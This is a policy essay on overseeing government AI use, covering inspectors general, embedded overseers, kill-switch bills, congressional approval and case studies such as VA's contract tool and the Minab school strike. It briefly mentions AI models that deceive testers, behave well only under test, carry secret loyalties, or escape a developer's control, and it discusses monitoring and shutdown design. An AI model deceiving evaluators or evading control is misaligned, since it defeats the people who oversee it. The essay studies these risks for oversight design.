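Had a government shutdown not stopped work for 24 days, the warning might have reached managers in about two months, not counting detection time. VA's own guidance had warned in July 2023 that generative AI could seriously harm veterans' privacy and safety, more than two years before the IG's office opened its review.

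VA acted on the alert before the full report appeared. It gave the patient safety center a place on a committee that assesses AI. In 2025 the center had asked for an AI category in the error-reporting system, which VA shares with the Defense Department, but had received no formal decision. After the alert, the center planned to add the category in a forthcoming update. It also supplied safety information for VA to include when it introduces new AI tools.

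The larger changes will take longer. The final report recommended that VA define which clinical uses it permits, consider applying the safeguards it uses for Ambient AI Scribe, and make AI part of its patient safety programs. VA accepted the first recommendation "in principle" and the other two outright. VA also promised rules for testing and monitoring the tools, with penalties for inappropriate use.

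Neither the alert nor the report asked VA to suspend the tools in the meantime. VA also turned on web search for Copilot Chat, which had lacked it during the review, so by June clinicians had a different tool from the one the inspectors had studied. With managers cooperating, the alert improved coordination fairly quickly, but patients still faced much the same risk.

### Adding technical expertise

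The VA team consisted of a psychologist, a social worker, a lawyer and a doctor. That was reasonable for reviewing how a health system manages AI, but investigating whether someone had secretly altered a frontier model would take different skills. The team's published method lists no technical tests of the tools. For error rates, the team cited an outside study of AI-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of the hallucinations judged capable of affecting a patient's diagnosis or care if left uncorrected.

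In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a single US government project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task. The paper treats IGs and GAO as a useful foundation for auditing such a project. If the project were a defense contract, the Defense Department's IG could oversee it. GAO has experience with public-private programs, having reported on the government's effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

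But Hastings-Woodhouse thinks neither is likely to have the technical expertise to test how the project manages risk. A model might deceive its testers, or behave well in tests but fail in unfamiliar situations. An auditor who only confirmed that staff had run the required tests would miss both problems. The paper therefore recommends a specialist audit team, possibly under a special IG like the one for Afghanistan. The team would look for ways the project's safety methods could fail. It could recruit from independent AI evaluators such as METR and from risk managers in other dangerous industries, although few people know both AI and auditing.

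These auditors would hear about problems sooner than an ordinary IG would. Technical staff would report dangerous capabilities to them and to the project's leaders at the same time. If a worker halted a model's training, a compliance team might receive a written justification within the hour. The auditors could not stop work themselves, but any technical worker could order a short pause, and a board with authority from Congress would decide whether to extend it.

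The proposal is mainly about a project whose leaders want to avoid a catastrophe and need accurate information. It explicitly leaves aside the risk that such a project would concentrate power in too few hands. A specialist team could help uncover that kind of misuse, but a leader responsible for it could ignore the team or cut off its information.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes a narrower job for IGs. Agencies would audit their own AI systems, while IGs would investigate failures and judge whether the agencies' audits were good enough. GAO would provide further outside review, and a central office would examine the systems with the greatest impact. Under this proposal, IGs and GAO would still need more technical capacity.

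Each agency would also keep a dossier on any AI system it relied on to make rules or decide individual cases. The dossier would record what the system is for, what data it uses, how well it performs, who is responsible for it and how it has changed. An IG could then start from the dossier instead of spending weeks reconstructing the system's history. If VA had kept a dossier on Copilot Chat, the file would have shown when the tool gained web search.

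Officials of the agency under review would write the dossier, so an IG would still have to check it against the audit log. The agency might also have no dossier on some systems, such as a chatbot that an intelligence analyst uses to look for critics of the government, because the analyst is neither making a rule nor deciding a case.

### Would the reforms save time?

Other reformers want to change how IGs use their existing powers. Paul Light, a scholar of public administration, argued in *Monitoring Government* (1993) that IGs had concentrated too much on compliance, which means catching people who break rules and recommending tighter controls. He contrasted this with building capacity, which means giving agencies the staff, systems and structures to do the work properly. Compliance work is attractive because it produces many findings and the remedies are usually cheap and quick. At VA,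 a system for labeling AI-written records would build capacity. It would help doctors notice errors and give the next inspector something to examine.

Eichenthal and colleagues want IGs to care less about outputs, the things their offices produce, such as audits and indictments, and more about outcomes, which are changes in people's lives or in how well a program works. They urge IGs to choose work that protects vulnerable people, improves government and supports fair elections. They also want IGs to say publicly when a program is succeeding, as Chicago's IG did in 2023 after staff made unannounced visits to homeless encampments and found that the city was largely following its own rules for cleaning them.

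Outcomes are harder to measure than outputs, as one of the article's examples shows. Wisconsin's health department IG uncovered fraud in a program for mothers at high risk, made eight criminal referrals and helped remove dishonest providers. Those outputs are substantial, but Black infant mortality in the state averaged 12.9 deaths per 1,000 births in 2020–2022 and 12.7 in 2022–2024. Nobody should expect a fraud investigation alone to change that rate quickly, so the rate would be a poor way to judge the IG.

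For misuse of AI, a fairer measure might be the number of days from the first improper use until the agency stopped it. Judging IGs by that number, rather than by money recovered, would give them a reason to issue alerts early. The measure would still miss abuses that the IG's work had prevented.

Of these reforms, better records and specialist staff could help inspectors general detect misuse sooner, and a dedicated emergency channel could speed up the warning that follows. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a system the government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence warnings to the White House. In its first year, the system cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one, but it could carry only warnings that somebody had already recognized as urgent.

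Inquiries could also become faster. Sinnar proposes letting IGs subpoena former officials to testify about their time in government, which would make it harder for officials to avoid questions by resigning. Dossiers would save time on background research. But at VA, more than half of the 240 days from opening the review to publishing the full report passed after the inspectors had finished analyzing the evidence. Technical specialists would not have shortened that period much. The early alert helped more, because managers could respond while the office was still preparing the report.

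None of these reforms would do much to make agencies act faster. VA's target for completing the recommendations is about ten months after the final report. A better report might embarrass an agency into moving faster, and publishing more IG reports, as Sinnar proposes, could add to that pressure, but the agency's managers would still decide how quickly to act.

Congress could give IGs the power to enforce their recommendations, but Sinnar warns against making them much more powerful. IGs' lack of enforcement power almost certainly helps explain why they feel free to criticize agencies strongly. An IG who could shut down an agency's AI system would be responsible for whatever the agency could no longer do, and might hesitate to report a problem that seemed to require shutting the system down.

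## The case for oversight during the decision or before it

Even with better records and faster alerts, an inspector general (IG) depends on an agency's managers to act in time. Some writers therefore want embedded oversight of the riskiest AI systems, and others want the law to require prior approval for them.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that retrospective supervision stops working as a way to manage risk once AI systems act on their own. Regulators assume that the people they hold responsible can foresee the risks and control them, and an AI agent that chooses its own methods weakens both assumptions. The paper is about companies under British and European regulators. Its reasoning applies best to agencies that lose track of what their AI is doing, and less well to an official who knowingly misuses a system.

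### Overseers inside AI companies

Most proposals for embedded oversight of AI concern the companies that build it. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) proposed that the government place auditors inside companies whose AI systems affect national security. They took the idea from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at power plants. The AI auditors would see security-relevant information, attend staff meetings and regularly interview employees.

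These auditors were meant to detect problems, while others had the power to respond. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI system rapidly speeds up AI research and its developer starts to lose control. The paper called for the government to halt the system's development within 48 hours of spotting the warning signs and to secure its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

Later proposals place less weight on where overseers sit. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that inspectors need to be at a nuclear plant because its processes are physical, while bank supervisors can do almost everything remotely. It argues that AI supervision will probably be more like bank supervision. Supervisors would need to be able to demand any record, follow the company continuously and get to know it well. This takes many people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff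 to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The essay argues that this is affordable for AI because only three to six American companies work at the frontier. Far more federal agencies than that could use frontier AI, so embedded overseers in government would have to concentrate on a few of the riskiest systems.

Advocates disagree about whether overseers should have the power to stop a decision. Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that they should. Under Wills's proposal, the law would forbid companies to train the largest models unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would usually begin with informal advice, but they could delay a deployment, order changes or revoke a license.

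The policy writer Leicht would give embedded overseers no such authority. In a 2026 essay, written after a swarm of AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Leicht proposes that independent organizations station evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would read internal messages and logs, question executives and, if they saw an imminent danger, call someone in government who could intervene. Leicht prefers private evaluators partly because putting government officials inside companies would be too intrusive. Leicht admits that the proposal relies heavily on the executive branch, and that people who distrust the administration will like it less. This is a serious weakness when officials are misusing AI, because the person who answers the call may be involved.

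The same disagreement runs through proposals for federal law. Under the framework OpenAI published in June 2026, an evaluator could not block a deployment, while a competing framework would let the government block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Two House bills from July 2026 would give stopping power to members of the Cabinet:

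- **The FRONTIER Act** would make the largest developers hire a licensed outside evaluator. An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for 90 days at a time. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and then go to court, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).
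- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order anything from cutting off one user to shutting down a whole system. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary five days to answer, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The bill's text treats silence from the Secretary as a refusal.

Neither bill would do much about misuse by officials. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that sell access to AI, and most of the incidents that would trigger it involve a system doing something its developer or operator did not intend. A system that listed the president's critics on request would be doing what its operator intended. But Congress could adapt the bills' time limits, graduated stops and appeals.

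### An embedded office for a government AI project

The following design combines proposals from several authors, none of whom has proposed the whole design. It assumes that an agency, or a project under direct government control, runs a frontier AI system on its own computers.

| | Design | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | GAO employs a separate team with security clearances and moves its members at least every five years | Forethought, Wills |
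| **Access** | The team receives a live copy of the audit log, sees the system's instructions and permissions, attends meetings and interviews staff | Wasil and colleagues, Wills |
| **Triggers** | An unapproved use, a new tool or data source, a gap in the log, a credible complaint, or a refusal to hand over records | O'Keefe, Forethought |
| **Short stop** | A technical employee of the project suspends one user or function for up to 72 hours | Hastings-Woodhouse, AI Kill Switch Act |
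| **Long stop** | A board outside the project suspends some or all of the system for up to 45 days | Hastings-Woodhouse, FRONTIER Act summary |
| **Review** | A federal judge ends the suspension or extends it for up to 90 days at a time | FRONTIER Act summary |

The overseers would work for GAO because it belongs to Congress, which means the President could not fire them. For the same reason, they probably could not order an executive agency to stop, so they would instead ask one of the project's engineers to pause the suspicious use. The law would protect an engineer who agreed, and one who refused would have to explain why in writing. The head of the project could lift the pause, but only with written reasons that went to the congressional committees the same day.

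The live copy of the log is probably the most important feature, because overseers would not have to request records from the people they were watching. Forethought wants the government to log its use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records, which would limit officials' freedom to delete them. It also wants software to send warnings about suspicious behavior directly to a court or congressional committee.

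A stop could be partial. The AI Kill Switch Act lists measures short of a full shutdown, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving essential work to an older version. It would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating data after a stop. If the same rule applied to an agency, an IG would have evidence for a later investigation.

The FRONTIER Act's rule on who must justify a suspension would need to change. The Act requires the government to do so because a suspension restricts a private business. An agency has no comparable right to run an AI system, so Congress could require the agency to justify restarting the system.

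The earlier example of the official who plans to sell a list of informants on day 30 shows what such an office could add. Suppose the overseers notice the searches in the log on day 2, instead of learning about them from a colleague's tip on day 10. An engineer suspends the official's account that afternoon, and the board has until day 5 to extend the suspension. If the agency head is involved and lifts the suspension on day 3, the committees find out that day and the board can still act. The design would fail if the overseers mistook the searches for ordinary work, or if the official had already copied the list elsewhere.

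It would also struggle if the President were behind the misuse. The President could probably fire the board's members, which would leave only the judge to stop the system.

### Congressional approval before deployment

O'Keefe would have Congress decide whether the government may use the riskiest AI systems at all. The scheme resembles the Senate's confirmation of senior officials, except that both houses would vote and the subject would be an AI system. It would work as follows:

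1. Congress lists "Protected Use Cases", the areas where abuse would most threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would help least. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments.
2. Congress bans AI in those areas unless a statute specifically allows it. The ban works like the Posse Comitatus Act, which stops the regular military from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it.
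3. Congress exempts systems that are unlikely to replace civil servants on a large scale, such as AI built for one narrow task. It also exempts testing and development, since agencies need to build a system before they can describe it.
4. The agency develops a prototype with a generous budget. It briefs the relevant committees as it goes and asks them which tests to run.
5. The President sends Congress a detailed proposal covering the models, safeguards, test results, permitted users and purposes, and the changes the agency may make later.
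6. The two branches negotiate, and Congress approves the deployment by passing an ordinary law. The President must sign it, or Congress must override a veto.

Federal employees who willfully broke the ban, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. O'Keefe compares this to the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend money that Congress has not appropriated. The penalties for vendors might deter more than those for officials, because a company has more to lose than a loyal official who expects a pardon.

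Congress could attach conditions to its approval, such as an expiration date, regular reports, or automatic cancellation if any required safeguard is broken. It could approve a small deployment first and expand it as confidence grew. It could also approve security fixes and user interface improvements in advance while forbidding the agency to adapt the system to riskier work.

O'Keefe favors approving individual systems because nobody can write rules for every choice that goes into one. For example, legislators would struggle to define good character for an AI model in a statute, but they could more easily judge whether a particular model had shown it in tests, much as senators judge a nominee's record.

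O'Keefe argues that automating the executive branch without closer congressional oversight would almost certainly end badly, even though it is reasonable to worry that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. Detailed congressional control also has precedents. Early Congresses decided how many troops the army had and what rations they received, and Congress still takes part in major defense purchases.

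To make up for the lack of expertise, O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office. It would fill the role for AI that the Office of Technology Assessment once filled as Congress's technical adviser. Each party would have its own experts, with some shared nonpartisan staff, so that members of both parties had advice they trusted. The office would run some tests itself and check the quality of tests by agencies and outside groups. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, also wants Congress to rebuild the technical staff it lost in 1995. O'Keefe concedes that such resources alone are unlikely to revive Congress.

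The default ban answers part of the gridlock objection. If Congress did nothing, the riskiest systems would stay out of use, which would protect citizens from abuse but also prevent useful government work. Agencies would then be tempted to describe a real deployment as a test, or a general system as a narrow one. Congress could vote on proposals in the annual defense and intelligence bills, but the technology changes every few months.

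The reply works less well when the President's party controls Congress and Congress votes quickly. Congress might then approve a vaguely described system with few conditions, and the original statute could not prevent this, because one Congress cannot bind the next.

### What each approach would miss

Officials who need prior approval may not start without it, even if they disagree with the overseers. But Congress can judge only the system that the President describes. Suppose that in March Congress approves a model for finding tax fraud, and in June an official asks the model which tax officials have been talking to journalists. The law forbids that use, but the approval in March does not help anyone detect it.

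Embedded overseers could see the request in June and notice when the agency gave the model a new tool or connected it to another database. Without a list of approved purposes, though, they would have to argue that the new use was improper, and an agency under pressure could easily dispute that. A law like O'Keefe's would give them such a list to check the log against. O'Keefe also expects Congress to keep watching a system after approving it, so the two approaches fit together fairly well.

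The main weakness of embedded overseers is that they may grow too close to the people they watch. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* acknowledges that this risk tends to be greater under its model than under other kinds of regulation. Supervisors have wide discretion, work largely in secret and depend on the cooperation of the company's staff. Some hope for a better-paid job at the company, and others come to share its outlook. In an intelligence agency, pay would probably matter less than outlook, since the overseers would hear every day about the threats the agency was trying to stop.

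The essay lists several remedies that Wills has suggested. Regulators could rotate supervisors, make them wait several years before joining an organization they had supervised, have other bodies check their work, and assign someone to argue the opposite case. They could also examine one issue across several organizations at once, so that a practice that had come to seem normal in one place stood out. But a newly rotated overseer may take months to learn what ordinary use of a system looks like, and could miss an abuse that an experienced colleague would have recognized.

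Congress is less likely to grow close to an agency's engineers, but legislators might approve a system because their party's President wants it or because a contractor would build it in their district.

Overseers of either kind also need tests that work. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in the Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* This matters most for hidden flaws, such as a secret loyalty built into a model. An overseer may recognize an improper request in a log without an advanced test, but neither Congress nor an embedded team can rule out a flaw that nobody knows how to detect.

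### Emergencies, secrecy and shared blame

Outside consent could take too long in a war or an emergency. O'Keefe's scheme partly avoids this problem because Congress would approve a system once, before it entered service, rather than each time someone used it. The suggested list of protected uses is also largely domestic, so the military would not need a vote to use AI against a foreign army. But a new kind of attack might call for a system that Congress had never considered. Forethought, which supports more safeguards, accepts that slower adoption is a disadvantage when a democracy also has to survive foreign competition.

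An emergency exception would help, like the one that lets agencies override the freeze on a disputed contract. But it would also give a dishonest leader an obvious way around the rules, since people who seize power often claim there is an emergency. A safer exception would last only a few days, keep the logs running and require a vote of Congress to renew it. Officials could respond to a real attack at once but would soon have to defend their claim of an emergency.

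Secrecy is harder to deal with. O'Keefe would give the new research office cleared staff and secure computers so that it could examine classified proposals. Congress could put sensitive details in a classified annex, as it already does with intelligence bills. But voters could not tell whether the safeguards were adequate, or whether embedded overseers had grown too friendly with the agency. More people would also hold valuable secrets, and Wills warns that supervisors may become targets for hackers. *Dedicated continuous supervision* suggests that supervisors inspect a model's inner workings on site rather than take a copy away.

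Approval can also spread the blame. If Congress approves a system that officials later abuse, its members have a reason to play down the abuse, and the officials can say that Congress knew what it was voting for. An embedded overseer who watched for months without objecting is in a similar position. Overseers may also have too little power. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that an organization can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

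Clear rules would reduce both problems. Congress could state that an overseer's silence is never consent and that officials cannot use it as a defense. The overseers could record each request for a stop and the answer they received, so that later investigators could see who knew what. Congress's share of the blame would be harder to remove, but new members could at least reconsider an approval that expired every two years.

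### Who could lawfully hold a veto

The Constitution limits who can block the executive branch. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single house of Congress overturn an executive decision. Congress must act by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the President, so it could not give a committee a veto over an agency's AI system.

O'Keefe's scheme appears to satisfy this rule, because both the ban and each approval would be ordinary laws. But a President who wanted to misuse AI could veto the ban, and overriding that veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Withdrawing an approval early would be just as hard. An expiry date avoids this difficulty, because the approval lapses unless Congress renews it. A President might still argue that banning a military system intrudes on the powers of the commander in chief, but that argument would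 probably be weaker for domestic policing than for a battlefield.

GAO could not take over the veto either. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give GAO's head the power to carry out the law, because Congress can remove that official. GAO administers the freeze on disputed contracts, but agencies can override the freeze. GAO's overseers in the design above can therefore only ask for a stop.

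An independent commission became a less natural alternative on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect commissioners from dismissal if they exercise executive power, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but "may not foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. A board that could suspend a government AI system would very likely exercise executive power, so the President could dismiss its members.

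The ruling may even affect the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that inspired the proposals for resident inspectors. Critics say the administration could use the ruling against the commission, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy development* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026).

An IG with a veto would have the same weakness. The President can already remove the IGs of the major departments, so one who blocked a project the President wanted might soon be fired. The veto would also conflict with the auditing rules against self-review. Congress could rewrite some of those rules, but it could not give an IG executive power and also make the IG independent of the President.

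An executive official could still hold a veto over subordinates. The President could dismiss that official, but would have little reason to do so for stopping a mid-level official's misuse of a system.

A federal judge is the most promising choice to check misuse by the President or a Cabinet secretary. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices without executive power. Judges serve for life and already decide whether to grant search warrants. A special federal court also reviews requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret.

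However, a judge can decide only legal questions, such as whether an agency had used a system for a purpose Congress had not approved, and not whether the use was wise. The judge's power to stop misuse would therefore depend on how precisely Congress had described the permitted uses. Someone would also have to bring the case, and courts might refuse to hear one from GAO because they are often reluctant to settle disputes between Congress and the President. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the agency itself to ask a judge for permission to resume using the system after a suspension, much as investigators apply for a warrant.

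An IG could contribute to this arrangement without holding a veto. If the IG's hotline received a tip, the office could pass the evidence to the embedded overseers and the board while the misuse was still going on. It could later audit both the project and its overseers without having approved either.

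## How long reviews take, and how fast the decisions run

Whether reviews come too late depends partly on how long they take and how fast the decisions are made, and four recent cases have enough known dates to compare the two. They concern an AI tool that helped pick government contracts to cancel, a political appointee's access to the systems that pay the government's bills, a missile strike on a school in Iran, and text messages in which the Secretary of Defense disclosed plans for an attack. AI also helped choose the targets in Iran, though the extent is disputed. AI was not central to the other two cases, but they show how quickly inspectors general and GAO review politically sensitive conduct.

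### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. VA had about 90,000 contracts, according to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk then ran. The department's own count was 76,000. Spending one hour on each of 90,000 contracts would have taken 375 VA employees working eight hours a day for all 30 days.

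Lavingia instead used an AI tool to review the contracts, and the nonprofit news organization ProPublica (2025) obtained its code and the contracts it flagged. He started on March 17 and finished a first version on the second day, using AI to help write it. The tool gave the opening of each contract to an OpenAI language model, which extracted details such as the price. The tool then labeled the contract "MUNCHABLE" if the model judged that VA could do without it.

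ProPublica showed the code to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, and all called it flawed. The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Its instructions were to spare "direct patient care", but they did not explain what else a hospital needs to treat patients, so it flagged internet service for VA offices. ProPublica found that the model marked one contract for cancellation even though it had failed to extract a single detail about it. That contract paid for maintenance of the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely.

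The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica confirmed that VA had canceled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research. VA said it had canceled nearly 600 contracts in total, but the tool cannot have led to most of those cancellations, because the department had announced 585 of them on March 3, two weeks before Lavingia arrived.

VA replied that its own employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed every decision several times. Lavingia said that nobody canceled a contract without human review and that VA staff corrected the tool's errors. Outsiders could not easily check this. Employees told ProPublica that the process was too opaque for them to see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before the tool existed, some had only hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters.

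The AI's part in the process was easier to examine than the people's, because Lavingia published the code in late March and the model had written a reason for each label. This supports Forethought's argument that AI systems leave better records than people do. But a record of the AI's recommendations does not show who acted on them or why.

A leak led to the quickest correction, before the tool existed. In late February, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs announced plans to cancel hundreds of contracts, and someone leaked a list of more than 870 to Congress and the press. Many covered services such as suicide prevention and radiology. According to a letter from two members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), VA's leaders then paused some cancellations and reversed others. About a week after the first announcement, the total had fallen to 585.

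That letter, dated June 13, 2025, asked VA's acting IG to review the cancellations. The senators wanted to know what each canceled contract was for, who approved Lavingia's code and whether using it broke any rules. They wrote 87 days after Lavingia built the tool and a week after ProPublica's first article about it. Despite dozens of emails, VA had not given Congress a complete and accurate list of the cancellations.

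A letter from senators does not require an IG to open a review. But if the office had started that day and worked as fast as it later did on VA's AI chat tools, it would have issued an interim alert in mid-September and a full report in February 2026, more than ten months after the President's 30-day deadline.

A late report could still have done some good, because VA can sign new contracts for most of what it canceled. But it cannot go back and provide the care patients missed in the meantime. The senators' staff counted more than 15 contracts for nursing home care among some 650 that VA had ended between January 20 and May 30. ProPublica reported that hospital staff also warned in internal emails about the loss of contracts to maintain cancer registries. Staff can usually fill gaps in a registry later.

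### DOGE's access to Treasury payment systems

The Bureau of the Fiscal Service, part of the Treasury, makes almost 90% of the federal government's payments, worth more than $6 trillion a year. In January 2025 the Treasury hired two people for its DOGE team and let them see the bureau's payment systems. One could log in directly, while the other could ask bureau staff to open a system and show the data on their screens.

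GAO and the Treasury's IG both investigated, and their reports document the case almost day by day. The dates below come mainly from GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| **January 30, 2025** | The employee who will get direct access emails payment data on more than 350 people to DOGE staff at another agency |
| **January 31** | The bureau gives that employee access to two payment systems, and by mistake includes the power to change data in one |
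| **February 1** | The bureau corrects the mistake |
| **February 4** | Two senators ask GAO to investigate |
| **February 6** | The employee resigns and loses access; the Treasury's IG opens an audit |
| **February 8** | A court order bars the DOGE team from the payment systems |
| **March 2025** | The Treasury discloses the email in court filings |
| **April 28, 2026** | GAO publishes its report |
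| **June 8, 2026** | The IG publishes its report |

The IG's office opened its audit six days after the employee gained access to payment data, according to a letter quoted in PYMNTS's *Treasury IG and GAO Investigate DOGE Access to Federal Payment Systems*. The employee left that same day, and the audit took 487 days. Under the timing condition, detection was fast, but the inquiry was far too slow to affect this employee's access.

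The bureau itself caught the most dangerous error. An administrator misread a request that had been amended several times, and for one day the employee's account had permission to create, alter or delete data in the system that agencies use to certify payments. Staff noticed the next day, and the employee did not log in to the system until February 5, so nobody used the extra access. GAO found no evidence that the employee had changed any data.

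An employee of the bureau emailed a file of names and payment amounts from the US Agency for International Development to another federal agency, and nobody caught it in time. The file was protected with a password, but the employee put the password in the same message. The bureau's software did not block the email because the bureau had set it up mainly to stop personal data from leaving the government. Staff found the email only when they examined the employee's laptop after the resignation. Officials judged the risk to be low, since the file held no Social Security numbers or addresses. Still, even the court order came nine days after the email, too late to undo the disclosure if a recipient had already read the file.

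The two reviews reached different verdicts. *Fiscal Service’s Sensitive Payment Systems’ Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026), by Treasury's Office of Inspector General (OIG), found that the bureau had followed its rules on granting and removing access for 19 of 20 users. GAO looked closely at the twentieth user, tested 14 safeguards, and found that the bureau had fully applied only five. The employee had not signed the security rules or finished the required training, and nobody held an exit interview.

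Both findings can be true, because auditors who check how a system treats ordinary users may reasonably conclude that it works well, yet miss how easily a well-connected newcomer can get around it. Exceptional users like this matter more than ordinary ones when the concern is misuse by powerful officials.

More than a year later, GAO could reconstruct from system logs what the employee with a login had done. It could not list what the other employee had seen, because looking at a colleague's screen leaves no log under the viewer's name. Neither former employee had answered GAO's requests to talk.

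The reports did settle some important facts. In early 2025 people feared that DOGE had been able to alter federal payments, and GAO established that it had this ability for a day and never used it. Some confusion remained after the report. In a July 2026 letter to the Treasury, Warren and Wyden (2026), the senators who had asked for GAO's review, wrote that the employee had had access "for over a year", but GAO's dates show that the access lasted about a week.

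The reviews may also prevent a repeat. The bureau accepted the aims of all nine of the IG's recommendations and agreed with three of GAO's six, without saying whether it agreed with the rest. For example, it promised to ensure that new users complete security training before they get access.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. A letter from members of the U.S. Senate (2026) put the reported death toll at about 120 children and at least 175 people in all. If that is right, it was the American military's deadliest incident for civilians since 1991. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

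American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. They relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials said the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Maven included Anthropic's AI model Claude, which ranked targets and drafted a legal justification for each strike, Air Force Times reported. Accounts of how many targets the software suggested that day range from hundreds to roughly 1,000.

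It is unclear whether AI contributed to the error. The school stood beside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had once been part of the same compound. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike probably resulted from a common human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar case, noting that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets and had identified the Minab base, a fixed site, long before. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

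The campaign's speed could have contributed to the strike on the school even if no AI system picked the target. The target information was out of date, and analysts could not update everything before the strikes began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which cites CNN. If software lets commanders attack 1,000 targets in a day, someone has to check 1,000 entries beforehand, and an old error that analysts might have caught in a slower campaign can get through. This explanation is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it.

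The error was years old. Satellite images show that a fence separated the school from the base by about 2016. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times. Reviewers had more than six years to discover that analysts' corrections were not reaching the database, although nobody could have reviewed the strike itself in the minutes before it happened.

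Within a week of the strike, an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that the military had opened a formal investigation by March 11. In April, the findings went to US Central Command, which directed the war. An official later said that Central Command had needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, according to the website of the television station KEYT. The Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

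On July 13 more than two dozen senators demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike within a week, along with a plan to prevent another such strike. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was "ongoing" (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump had said in June that he did not think the missile was American. By November 26, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon still had not released its findings, according to Newsweek.

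No IG did any of this work. The military inquiry reported to the command that had carried out the strike, and that command's superiors could decide when to make the result public. IGs entered the case on June 3, 95 days after the strike. The IGs of the Defense Department, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development were then preparing a comprehensive review of the war, according to *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026). A review of a whole war may also include little about any one target.

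The delay in publishing suggests that slow investigation is not always the problem. Investigators had the basic answer within a week and formal findings within about two months. An IG's audit would probably have taken longer, but an IG must normally send its report to Congress and publish what the law allows, while a commander can withhold an internal investigation. Neither would have helped the schoolchildren, but an early unclassified warning about stale data might have helped people living near the next target.

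### The Signal messages

The Defense Department's IG has also reviewed a case in which the window lasted only hours. On March 15, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth used the messaging app Signal to tell a group of senior officials when American aircraft would strike targets in Yemen. Another official had added the Atlantic journalist Jeffrey Goldberg to the group by mistake. Goldberg revealed the messages on March 24.

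The IG opened a review on April 3, after the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for one, and published the report on December 4. The report found that Hegseth had sent sensitive details two to four hours before the strikes, from a personal phone and through an app the department had not approved for such information. This could have endangered the pilots and the mission. The report noted that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information.

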